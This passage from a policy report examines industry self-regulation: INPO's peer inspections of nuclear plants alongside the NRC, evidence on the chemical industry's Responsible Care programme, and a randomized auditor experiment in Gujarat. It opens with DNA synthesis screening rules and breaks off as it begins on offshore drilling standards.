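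Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. By August 2026 ministers were considering a screening law, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. The European Commission proposed a stronger system in December 2025. Every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU would have to screen, member states would audit suppliers according to risk, and fines could reach 5 percent of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the proposal in 2027.

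China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers but no national screening policy, although some of its largest companies belong to the IGSC. Mehta and Hopkins argue that American rules could influence foreign suppliers that want American customers, and estimate that an American requirement could plausibly reduce the risk from roughly half of orders worldwide.

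## Reactor operators who inspect one another, 1979 to 2026

An accident at one nuclear plant can close other companies' reactors and turn the public against all of them, whereas a DNA supplier that ships a dangerous order may do its competitors little harm. American electricity companies recognised this shared risk in 1979 and founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose staff and members inspect the members' plants. People who design safety bodies for other industries often use INPO as a model, as *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) does. But INPO has always worked alongside a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can close them. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement in safety since 1979 is due to INPO.

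### Why the owners needed one another

In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let out water that cooled the reactor's core. As UCLA Anderson Review's *What Delivers a 20-to-1 ROI in the Energy Business?* explains, control-room instruments wrongly showed the valve was closed. The operators took the wrong steps, and the core partly melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there noticed in time, but nobody passed the lesson to the crew at Three Mile Island.

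Industry executives began planning INPO within weeks of the accident. One of its founders told the NRC that the industry "had equated safety with compliance with regulation". A presidential commission then recommended that the industry set and police its own standards of excellence, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. By the end of 1980, every American utility that ran or was building a nuclear plant had joined INPO.

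In *Hostages of Each Other*, his 1994 study, Rees argues that the Three Mile Island accident transformed the industry's attitude to safety. The title refers to how one reactor owner's accident can harm the others. After the accident, the NRC temporarily closed other companies' reactors of the same make and stopped issuing new licences for a time. Federal law also requires every owner to contribute if an accident anywhere in the country costs more than the operator's private insurance covers. The maximum contribution was $5 million per reactor in 1979 and about $166 million by 2024.

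An owner could still save money by neglecting safety, but the other owners had an unusually strong reason to prevent that. There were only a few dozen owners, so they could keep track of one another. Most were also local monopolies at the time, so a utility didn't lose customers by teaching another how to run a reactor.

### How INPO puts pressure on a plant

To inspect a plant, INPO sends a team of its own staff and experienced people from other plants. Other operators are among the few people who know enough to judge how well a plant is managed. Around 1990 these visits happened about every 17 months. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* later put the interval at two years. The team watches people work and compares what it sees with written objectives that go beyond the NRC's minimum requirements. In 1985, for example, the notes on one plant recorded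 poor housekeeping, leaks into the radioactive-waste system and managers who spent too little time watching the work.

The team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting. The plant also gets an overall rating from INPO, which in the 1980s ran from 1 (best) to 5. INPO returns sooner to plants with poor ratings. In a closed session at an annual conference, chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst, and the executive whose plant comes last has to face the others, who would share the cost of an accident at that plant.

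INPO's former head, James Ellis, lists insurance rates among the reasons utilities take its assessments seriously. From 1984, the utilities' own insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, made access to INPO's evaluations a condition of cover for at least one company. Differences in premiums are probably a weak incentive by themselves. A separate liability policy once cost an average of about $800,000 a year, and a plant's safety record could lower that premium by up to 20 percent or raise it by up to 30 percent. The gap between the best and worst premium was about $400,000, roughly the cost of replacing one day's electricity from a single reactor in the mid-1990s. Losing cover would be far more serious, because a reactor can't legally operate without insurance.

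INPO also collects reports of near misses and sends warnings to every plant. In June 1989, a maintenance crew at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina put a cable in the wrong place while looking for an electrical fault. Two pumps stopped, and the operators had to shut the reactor down. INPO sent a report about the incident that September. In December, the NRC's staff decided the industry needed a warning, then learned that INPO had already sent one.

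Members also help one another directly. When the River Bend plant in Louisiana needed advice on reactor operations, an expert from a competing company spent a week there. Reliabilityweb reports that the plant used his suggestions successfully.

But INPO depends on the companies it judges. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes an unusual arrangement in which the industry oversees INPO but also gives it authority to press individual members to change. INPO can embarrass a chief executive, but it has no legal power to fine a company or close a reactor.

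### The sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors, tested this authority. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the plant's history in a letter to a director of Philadelphia Electric, the plant's owner. Austin (1988), the company's president, then forwarded the letter to the NRC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and warns the chief executive |
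| December 1985 | INPO gives the plant its lowest rating, 5 |
| June 1986 | The NRC fines the company $200,000 for repeated operator errors |
| October 1986 | INPO raises the rating to 4 |
| 24 March 1987 | The NRC learns that operators have been sleeping on duty |
| 31 March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut down |
| September 1987 | INPO lowers the rating to 5 again |
| January 1988 | Pate writes to the company's board |
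| April 1989 | The NRC allows the plant to restart |

INPO noticed the decline more than two years before the shutdown. Pate wrote to the chief executive and met him privately, and a small team returned between full evaluations to check on progress. The company responded with improvement plans, but INPO still thought its executives were too defensive. Even so, INPO raised the plant's rating five months before the NRC closed it.

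According to Pate, six General Electric engineers told the NRC about the sleeping operators after telling Philadelphia Electric's management hadn't helped. The company had hired the engineers to make the operators more professional. The tip did not come from INPO or the NRC's own inspectors. NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) confirms that the shutdown order came only a week after the tip. In later interviews, witnesses said that operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights, and that everyone in the control room had once been asleep.

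The company at first blamed the operators. Pate blamed senior management in his letter, and he told the board that moving the same managers to new positions would change little. He also asked the company to send the letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC. By the spring of 1988 the company's president had resigned and its chairman had retired early.

Pate had been making similar complaints for years, but the company replaced its leaders only after the NRC had closed the plant and could decide when it reopened. This fits Rees's view that INPO's influence depended partly on the NRC's power in the background. Fines would have been a much weaker threat than closure. The Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* describes that penalty for the company and fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 operators. At mid-1990s prices, the company's fine would have paid for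 about three days of replacement power for one reactor, and the plant had to stay shut for two years.

Pate also wanted the company to cut back its plans for extra monitors, because he thought they would weaken managers' sense of responsibility. He may have been right that there were too many, but people from outside the company had exposed the sleeping when its own managers had not.

Bill Reilly, co-chairman of the commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, similarly said that any version of INPO for the oil industry should supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

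### Reactors became more reliable

American reactors have improved a great deal since INPO began. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* reports that unplanned shutdowns fell nearly tenfold between 1985, when there were about 530, and 2007. Over roughly the same period, workers' exposure to radiation fell to about a sixth of its 1985 level. The average capacity factor, the share of its maximum possible output that a reactor produces, rose from about 56 percent in 1980 to 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000. It has since stayed around 90 percent.

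Capacity factor mostly measures productivity. Utilities can raise it by refuelling faster or less often, which doesn't necessarily make a reactor safer. Unplanned shutdowns are a better sign of danger because most follow an equipment failure or an operator's mistake. An emergency shutdown also puts heavy stress on equipment, which may cause another failure.

The best study of these shutdowns is by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by accident*. They followed 47 reactors from 1976 to 1991, through 5,349 periods of operation between one shutdown and the next. Their model can be written as

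risk on day t = b(t) · e^(a + cx)

Here b(t) is the pattern common to all reactors, which are more likely to fail just after a restart or late in a long run. The term a is the level of risk at a particular reactor in a particular period, x describes how recently that reactor was refuelled or repaired, and c is the effect of that work. The model therefore compares each reactor with itself at a similar stage of operation.

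| Period | Average risk of an unplanned shutdown (1976–79 = 1) | 95 percent confidence interval | Average length of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–79 | 1.00 | – | 26 days |
| 1980–85 | 0.80 | 0.73–0.87 | 33 days |
| 1986–91 | 0.51 | 0.46–0.56 | 53 days |

Experience alone does not explain this pattern well. Earlier research suggested that reactors' performance improves quickly at first and much more slowly after about ten years. But David and colleagues found that improvement sped up after 1985, when these reactors were entering or well into their second decade. That timing fits reforms that took years to put in place. For example, the number of full-scale control-room simulators rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988.

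The worst reactors also improved most. Twelve of the 15 riskiest improved by a statistically significant amount, compared with three of the 15 safest. Bad luck in the late 1970s probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the luckiest reactors should then have become worse, and on the whole they didn't. INPO and the NRC would both have had reason to concentrate on the worst plants. The two reactors at Peach Bottom were an exception, still at about 0.95 in 1986–91, nearly twice the average.

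The study also shows a serious weakness in the measure. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, the reactor with the lowest risk of an unplanned shutdown was the plant's other reactor, which had the same valve flaw as the one that was later damaged.

### Who deserves the credit

Every American operator belonged to INPO and answered to the NRC, so researchers have no comparison group. The NRC also became much stricter after 1979. It required better control rooms and more training, and in the late 1980s it kept several plants closed for years. GAO reported that the NRC carried out about 6,000 regular inspections a year. In 1982 the NRC cut back its inspections of management controls because INPO was doing similar work. The two bodies therefore partly replaced each other as well as adding to each other's work, which makes their effects even harder to separate.

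Changes of ownership might explain some later gains. When electricity markets opened to competition, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at these reactors with changes at unsold ones and found that safety improved after a sale. In her summary for LSE (2014), she reports fewer fires and serious enforcement actions but warns that the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected problems with the data and methods in this research. They found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. But much of the improvement came before these sales began in the late 1990s.

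Safety probably also improved because operators began to calculate what could go wrong, how likely it was and what would follow. Christian Blanco, Felipe Caro and Charles Corbett examined more than 25,000 incident reports from 1985 to 1998. According to UCLA Anderson Review, monthly safety incidents fell by 12 percent after plants adopted this method, and by 27 percent at plants that adopted it before the NRC required it. The early adopters may have been better managed to begin with, which could explain part of their larger gain.

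INPO very likely helped make reactors safer, since it trained people, spread warnings and concentrated on weak plants. But the evidence that INPO and the NRC together improved safety is much stronger than the evidence that INPO did so on its own.

### What secrecy buys

When managers tell INPO about a mistake at their plant, they help other plants avoid it. They would have reason to describe the mistake vaguely or keep quiet if what they said could reach a newspaper or become the basis for a fine, so INPO keeps its evaluations confidential. When GAO examined the arrangement in 1991, NRC inspectors had to read the evaluations of their plants but could not take copies or use them as grounds for enforcement.

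GAO found that over two years the NRC issued about 180 public safety notices but dropped about twelve others because INPO had already warned the industry privately. Operators still got those warnings but the public didn't, so GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had covered the same problem.

The campaign group Public Citizen later obtained 56 INPO reports and evaluations from 1992 and 1993. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, the NRC's public reports mentioned fewer than half of the shortcomings that INPO had found. INPO listed 35 problems with operator training and qualification, of which the NRC covered 13. The NRC replied that INPO looked at many things beyond safety. Nobody could independently confirm that the leaked reports were genuine, and Public Citizen opposed nuclear power, but the comparison shows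 that outsiders who relied on the NRC's public reports could miss many of the problems INPO found.

The group had also sued to obtain INPO reports held by the NRC. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could keep them secret, partly because companies might otherwise stop sharing such information.

Keeping the details of a near miss secret seems reasonable, particularly because utilities must report significant events to the NRC, which publishes those reports. Keeping the ratings secret is harder to justify. People who lived near Peach Bottom had no way of knowing that INPO had given it a 5, and researchers still can't check how well ratings predict trouble.

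INPO also defends its members' interests. In the 1990s it complained that NRC officials were interfering in how companies managed their plants, and Energy Daily's *Industry slams NRC interference, Selin orders IG review* reports that the agency's chairman asked for an independent investigation. The complaint may have had merit, but INPO depends on its members and so has a reason to prefer a less intrusive regulator.

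### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the water, which was at a pressure of more than 2,000 psi.

Investigators estimated that the corrosion had gone on for at least four years. Neither INPO's regular evaluations nor the NRC's inspections had found it, even though rust and boric acid had repeatedly clogged filters inside the building. In late 2001, the NRC's staff drafted an order to close the plant so that it could be inspected for cracks like those at similar reactors. The owner asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded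 that the agency's wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced this decision.

Someone had to clean the lid and look at the metal underneath to find the damage. Counting shutdowns could not have exposed it, because a company that puts off an inspection keeps its reactor running, which improves its capacity factor while the damage gets worse. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, which followed in 2004, urged managers to question their assumptions and put safety before production. This was sensible, but INPO had been giving similar advice since its founding.

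### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan also had a public regulator and an industry body that arranged visits between plants. Its nuclear companies set up a safety network after an accident at a fuel plant killed two workers in 1999, and the network became part of the Japan Nuclear Technology Institute in 2005. But the institute didn't pressure company presidents the way INPO pressures American chief executives, and the regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

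In 2000, a former General Electric inspector told the Japanese government that Tokyo Electric Power had concealed damage at its Fukushima Daiichi plant. Officials told the company his name and took two years to make the case public. In the United States, the NRC had closed the Peach Bottom plant a week after a similar tip.

The company was also slow to respond to the risk of a tsunami. Its engineers calculated in 2008 that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, whose defences assumed a maximum of about 6 metres. Managers asked for more studies and did not build higher defences. They gave the regulator the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami flooded the plant and three reactors melted down. Nobody with the power to demand action had acted on the warning in almost three years. A parliamentary investigation called the accident man-made and said that the industry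 had captured its regulators.

Japan created a more independent regulator in 2012, and the industry replaced its institute with the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute, which uses ratings and peer reviews modelled on INPO's. Most Japanese reactors stayed shut for years afterwards, so accident and shutdown figures are weak evidence of whether the new institute works.

### Other countries and new members

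Reactor operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. It sends teams from other operators to review members' plants and keeps their reports confidential. Membership did not lead Tokyo Electric Power to strengthen its defences before the Fukushima disaster. Afterwards, WANO decided to review plants every four years instead of every six. WANO has no regulator of its own to turn to if a company ignores its advice, so its influence depends heavily on the national regulator.

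INPO now tries to find problems between visits. In American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place says INPO continuously monitors data on plants' performance, down to individual components, and requests improvements when it sees large enough gaps. Plants get feedback sooner this way, although much of the data still comes from them. INPO has also admitted TerraPower, its first member developing a new generation of reactors, according to American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*.

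In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and license reactors faster, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners. If the NRC became less willing to close a badly run plant, INPO would find it harder to make a reluctant chief executive listen.

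## Measured effects on chemical plants and paid auditors, 1984 to 2016

In the chemical industry, unlike the nuclear industry, researchers can compare a safety scheme's members with non-members. In 1990 only about 130 of some 1,500 American chemical firms took part in Responsible Care, the industry's safety and environmental programme, and the government was already collecting pollution figures from both groups. Economists have used those figures to test whether the programme worked. Other economists later ran an experiment in India that randomly assigned auditors to factories.

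### From Bhopal to a worldwide programme

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The reaction released about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, over the city. The state government later attributed 3,787 deaths to the leak, and other estimates run to 15,000 or more. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. A Union Carbide team had inspected it in 1982 and warned that toxic material could escape. On the night of the leak, the tank's refrigeration was off and the flare meant to burn escaping gas was out of service.

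Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, trace the Responsible Care programme to a one-page statement of good intentions that the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote in 1979, five years before the Bhopal disaster. Dow Canada's surveys had found that people living within six kilometres of its plants had specific opinions about Dow, while people further away judged it by the whole industry, so Dow couldn't repair its reputation alone. A dozen companies signed the statement publicly in 1983, but several others balked, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge would use it as the standard of care after an accident. Bhopal and a poll showing wide public distrust led the association to make signing a condition of membership. Its leaders also hoped to prevent stricter laws.

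Company experts then drafted six codes with 152 requirements, covering chemicals from research to waste disposal. A panel of twelve unpaid outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates, sent each code back for an average of six or seven drafts.

The American trade association adopted its own version in 1989, after the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 percent over a decade. By 2000 chemical industries in 45 countries had some form of the programme. Many national associations didn't require their members to take part, and many programmes in developing countries had no audits.

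The American codes listed more than 100 management practices. They required firms to set targets but let each firm choose its own levels. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases". King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

### Why nobody checked

American members assessed their own progress each year and sent the association the results, signed by their chief executives. The association told companies in one publication to "move at the pace that's right for them". Its board consisted of executives from chemical firms, and antitrust law limited the penalties they could impose on competitors. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's official policy was to expel persistent offenders, but by the time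 King and Lenox wrote in 2000, it had expelled nobody for failing to meet the requirements.

The Canadian association had a further reason to avoid expulsions, because a company that left could still have an accident and damage everyone's reputation, but the other members would no longer have any influence over it. In 1995 Tioxide, then a member, received the largest penalty a court had ever imposed under federal environmental law. The association treated such violations as a "red flag" to consider case by case. According to Moffet and colleagues, it had asked only one company to leave over the programme, for neglecting public outreach.

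The association relied on embarrassment and help instead. Chief executives met every quarter in regional groups and reported their progress to one another, much as reactor owners do at INPO's annual conference. Large companies also taught smaller ones how to control toxic emissions, despite some early worries about helping competitors.

In 1994 the Canadian association announced that established members had implemented 98 percent of the codes. The members had reported this figure themselves, and critics, including some on the association's advisory panel, pushed for an independent check. That year the association began sending out verification teams made up of industry experts, a panel representative and a local resident.

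Canadian members' emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, fell by 63 percent between 1992 and 1999 while their output grew. But Moffet and colleagues note that new reporting rules, a government programme on toxic chemicals and legal limits on some substances also contributed. The association's members owned more than 90 percent of the country's chemical manufacturing capacity, which left few non-members to compare them with.

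### Members improved more slowly

King and Lenox made that comparison in the United States, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which plants report how much of each listed chemical they release. They followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant would normally release given its size and branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that amount.

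Members were dirtier than similar firms when the programme began. They were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, so they had more to gain from a better reputation. Economists expect this adverse selection when a scheme admits firms without checking them, though dirty firms did not rush to join later.

After 1990, members' scores improved more slowly than non-members'. The gap was small, about a tenth of the typical spread in firms' yearly changes. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself, the effect was no longer statistically significant. That comparison has little statistical power because it relies only on firms that joined or left during those years, and few did.

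They also compared the years before and after the programme began. Non-members' yearly reductions in pollution sped up by about 11 percentage points between the two periods, and members' by about 2. For individual plants, the figures were 13 and 6. The difference remained significant when they compared each firm and plant with itself over time. This is stronger evidence against the programme than the first test, although it relies on only three years of pre-programme data, from when plants were still new to reporting.

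The industry's total toxicity-weighted pollution fell by nearly half over the decade, so a simple before-and-after comparison could easily have made the programme look successful.

King and Lenox caution that members may have reported their emissions more fully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier. They add that the programme could also have driven improvement at firms that stayed out, by drawing campaigners' and officials' attention to those firms.

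### Correcting for who joined

Self-selection could still distort these comparisons if, for example, firms joined because they found pollution hard to cut and wanted help. Economists deal with this by looking for an instrumental variable, something that makes a firm more likely to join but has no other effect on its plants' pollution.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, give the example of a company that owns plants in New Jersey and Louisiana. If officials in New Jersey force it to clean up there, membership becomes cheaper because the company has to do some of the required work anyway. The whole company may therefore join, including the Louisiana plant, although nothing has changed in Louisiana.

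Here is a made-up version of the calculation.

| | Sister plants under pressure | Sister plants not under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Plants whose owner joined | 60% | 20% |
| Average pollution per plant | 104 | 100 |

Pressure on sister plants raised membership by 40 percentage points and average pollution by 4 units. If the pressure affected pollution only through membership, the plants it brought into the programme account for the whole rise, so joining increased their pollution by an average of 10 units each (4 ÷ 0.4).

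The calculation assumes that a company's plants in different states are linked only through its membership in the programme. If the company copied its cleaner New Jersey process in Louisiana, the programme would look better than it was. If it moved dirty production from New Jersey to Louisiana, the programme would look worse. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks on this assumption and also used other instruments, including whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, but no test can rule out every such link.

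The final version of their study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution at the average plant was falling by about 4 percent a year, so this increase offset more than three years of reductions. Membership also raised pollution relative to the plant's size by 15.1 percent.

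An earlier draft, with fewer plants, found no effect on average and increases of 7 to 9 percent only in some versions of the analysis. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, and there may have been none. But neither this work nor King and Lenox's found that membership made companies cut pollution faster.

### Fewer accidents, perhaps

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found nearly the opposite for accidents. They matched the pollution register with federal records of accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Their data covered 2,963 plants over the same years and included 304 such accidents.

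Members had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 for other firms, but members also ran larger and more hazardous plants. To correct for self-selection, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used an air-pollution law that required firms to install strict controls for certain hazardous pollutants. A firm that released mostly those pollutants had to cut them anyway, so complying with the programme's pollution code cost it little extra and it was more likely to join. The controls remove chemicals from air before it leaves the plant. They do little to prevent explosions or falls, so they shouldn't affect accidents directly.

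| Accidents a year per 100 member plants | Estimated without the programme | Estimated with the programme | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
| Process accidents and those involving breaches related to the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 |

There are good reasons to doubt the first row's estimate that the programme prevented 69 percent of serious accidents, which would be an extraordinary success for a scheme with no inspectors. The first two results are significant only at the 10 percent level, meaning that a programme with no effect would produce a result this strong up to one time in ten. The effect on fatal accidents isn't statistically significant. The second row counts a subset of the accidents in the first, yet its estimate of accidents without the programme is higher, so the two estimates can't both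 be right.

A simpler method, which matches member plants with similar plants outside the programme, gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. That is less than a quarter of the main estimate, but the economists still put the saving at about $180 million a year, based on $26 million of property damage per accident. Their calculation counts all 1,037 plants in the data as members, though fewer than 700 were members in a typical year, so the true saving would be smaller. Matching also can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as how careful the managers were to begin with.

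### Why pollution and accidents might differ

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think both results can be true, because firms had more to gain from preventing accidents than from cutting pollution. An explosion destroys the company's own property, raises its insurance costs and exposes it to lawsuits. Much of the harm from pollution falls on other people, and the law did not limit several of the chemicals on the register. Preventing accidents can also be cheaper, because managers can often reduce them by paying closer attention and correcting mistakes, and workers have an interest in cooperating. Cutting pollution usually means buying equipment or redesigning the process.

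The programme may have directed attention to safety by making chief executives sign a yearly report, answer to their peers and have their plants audit themselves, but it did not make anyone pay for new equipment.

The measurements differed too. Companies estimated their own emissions for the register, so a conscientious member could raise its reported pollution by estimating more carefully. An accident that causes a death or three hospital admissions is much harder to overlook. The two studies also used different instruments, which may explain some of the contrast. The finding that membership did not reduce pollution is firmer than the accident result because separate teams reached it using different methods. The accident result is plausible, but it comes from only one team and the estimates are imprecise.

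Responsible Care may instead have protected chemical firms from the effects of one another's accidents, which was one of its founders' aims. Barnett and King found that an accident at one firm did more harm to other firms after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had formed Responsible Care. But Canadian surveys still showed low public confidence in the industry in 1999.

### Certification from outside

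In 2002 the programme's vice president told the Duke Chronicle that the programme was taking criticism seriously, including Lenox's research. The association replaced the old codes with a single management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every American member needed certification from an outside auditor, which many critics had asked for.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, followed 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' accidents after 2005 with the change at other firms, and found that certification had no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants over the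 same period. In a draft of that study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) reported that members polluted more than non-members throughout, and that members' emissions fell at the same rate before and after 2005.

Serious accidents are rare enough that the first study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, certification clearly didn't transform the programme. One likely reason is that the auditors certified a management system rather than its results. Another is that members hired and paid their own auditors. The American studies can't separate these explanations, but the experiment in India tested the second directly.

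### A lottery for auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. An outside auditor measures the plant's air and water pollution and reports to the state regulator, which can order a plant to close. But the plant chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client.

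Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to change this, and describe the result in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a reformed audit system, which ran for two years from 2009.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A lottery |
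| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a fixed fee that covered the cost of proper measurement |
| Who checked the readings | Usually nobody | Independent engineers, who repeated a random fifth of them |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors, in the second year only |

A lottery decided which plants came under the reform, so the study did not need an instrumental variable. With hundreds of plants, the two groups should have started out much alike, so later differences are probably effects of the reform.

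Engineers also repeated measurements at plants with ordinary audits. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. The auditors had therefore caught at most about one violator in eight. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that they were inventing numbers rather than measuring carelessly.

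About 29 percent of ordinary readings wrongly showed that a plant complied with a limit. The reform cut these false reports by 80 percent, to around 6 percent of readings. The plants' pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the reductions came mostly from the worst polluters.

### Which change deserves the credit

Every reformed plant in the experiment got the lottery, the central payment and the repeat measurements together, so the data can't show how much each contributed. Only the extra pay for accuracy came separately, in the second year. By then the auditors had a year's experience of the checks, so comparing the two years can't cleanly isolate the effect of the extra pay.

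Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the reformed system than under the ordinary one. The reform therefore worked at least partly by changing auditors' financial incentives, not merely by bringing in more honest or more skilful people.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), by Short, Toffel and Hugill, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when one of them had audited the factory before, or when the team had less training. The audits were not randomly assigned, and factories that paid for their own may have differed in other ways. But the pattern fits the Gujarat result and suggests that changing who pays would help even without the other reforms.

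Better reports can reduce a plant's pollution only if someone acts on them. In Gujarat, the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, including closure, for extreme violators, and those plants cut their pollution most. Another experiment by the same four economists, published in 2018, supports this reading. The regulator roughly doubled its inspections at randomly selected plants, but average pollution hardly changed. Officials had already been using their judgement to visit the plants they suspected most, so many of the added visits went to plants whose violations were too small for the regulator to punish severely.

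The regulator made random assignment of auditors a general rule in 2015. The other parts of the package are harder to maintain, because someone has to run the payment pool and send out engineers every year.

### When firms keep a promise to police themselves

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied companies that audit themselves. Under a 1995 policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces or waives penalties for a company that finds its own violation, reports it promptly and fixes it. Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if the authorities had recently inspected them or taken some other enforcement action, and that offers of immunity also encouraged reports. Seemingly voluntary reports thus depend partly on the chance that an inspector will find the violation first.

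In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel followed, from 1993 to 2003, facilities covered by the federal air-pollution law to see which of those that promised to police themselves later complied better. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of penalties.

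To explain the apparent conflict between these two findings, Short and Toffel suggest that a company that makes the promise under direct threat does so to escape the threat, and loses interest once the danger has passed. General surveillance continues, and it reassures a willing company that its competitors aren't gaining by cheating. Facilities with poor records were much less likely to follow through, so the promise had the least effect at the plants that most needed to improve.

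Regulators take such promises into account. Toffel and Short (2011) found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that officials reduced their scrutiny of facilities that had reported their own violations. This seems justified, since those facilities then complied better and had fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals.

Li and Khanna's *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (2018) found that members of Responsible Care also received fewer of the inspections that officials plan in advance, which don't depend on how a plant is currently performing. These inspections may also have been more lenient, but members' overall chance of being inspected did not fall. Members had offered regulators only their membership, whereas a company that reports its own violation gives them a fact that they can check and that the company has reason to hide. The pollution studies give little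 reason to think members had earned the relief.

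## Offshore oil and aircraft makers trusted to check themselves, 1990 to 2026

American regulators trusted offshore oil companies and aircraft makers to do far more of their own checking than members of Responsible Care, who received fewer planned inspections. The government took many of its drilling rules from the oil industry's trade association, and it let Boeing's own employees approve most of the certification work on the 737 MAX. It relied on the companies in both cases because they employed most of the people who understood deep wells and flight controls, and it couldn't easily hire enough of its own.

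### Drilling rules from a trade association

The American Petroleum Institute (API) is the oil industry's main lobbyist and also sets technical standards. It issued its first in 1924 and says it now maintains about 500, a figure quoted by the campaign group Oil Change International. Industry committees write the standards by consensus. This works well for pipe threads, because every company wants parts that fit together, but members who would have to spend much more than others on a safety measure can hold out for a weaker standard.

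The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling until 2010, made dozens of API's standards legally binding by citing them in its own regulations. MMS also collected billions of dollars a year for the government from the companies it regulated, so it had a reason to keep them drilling.

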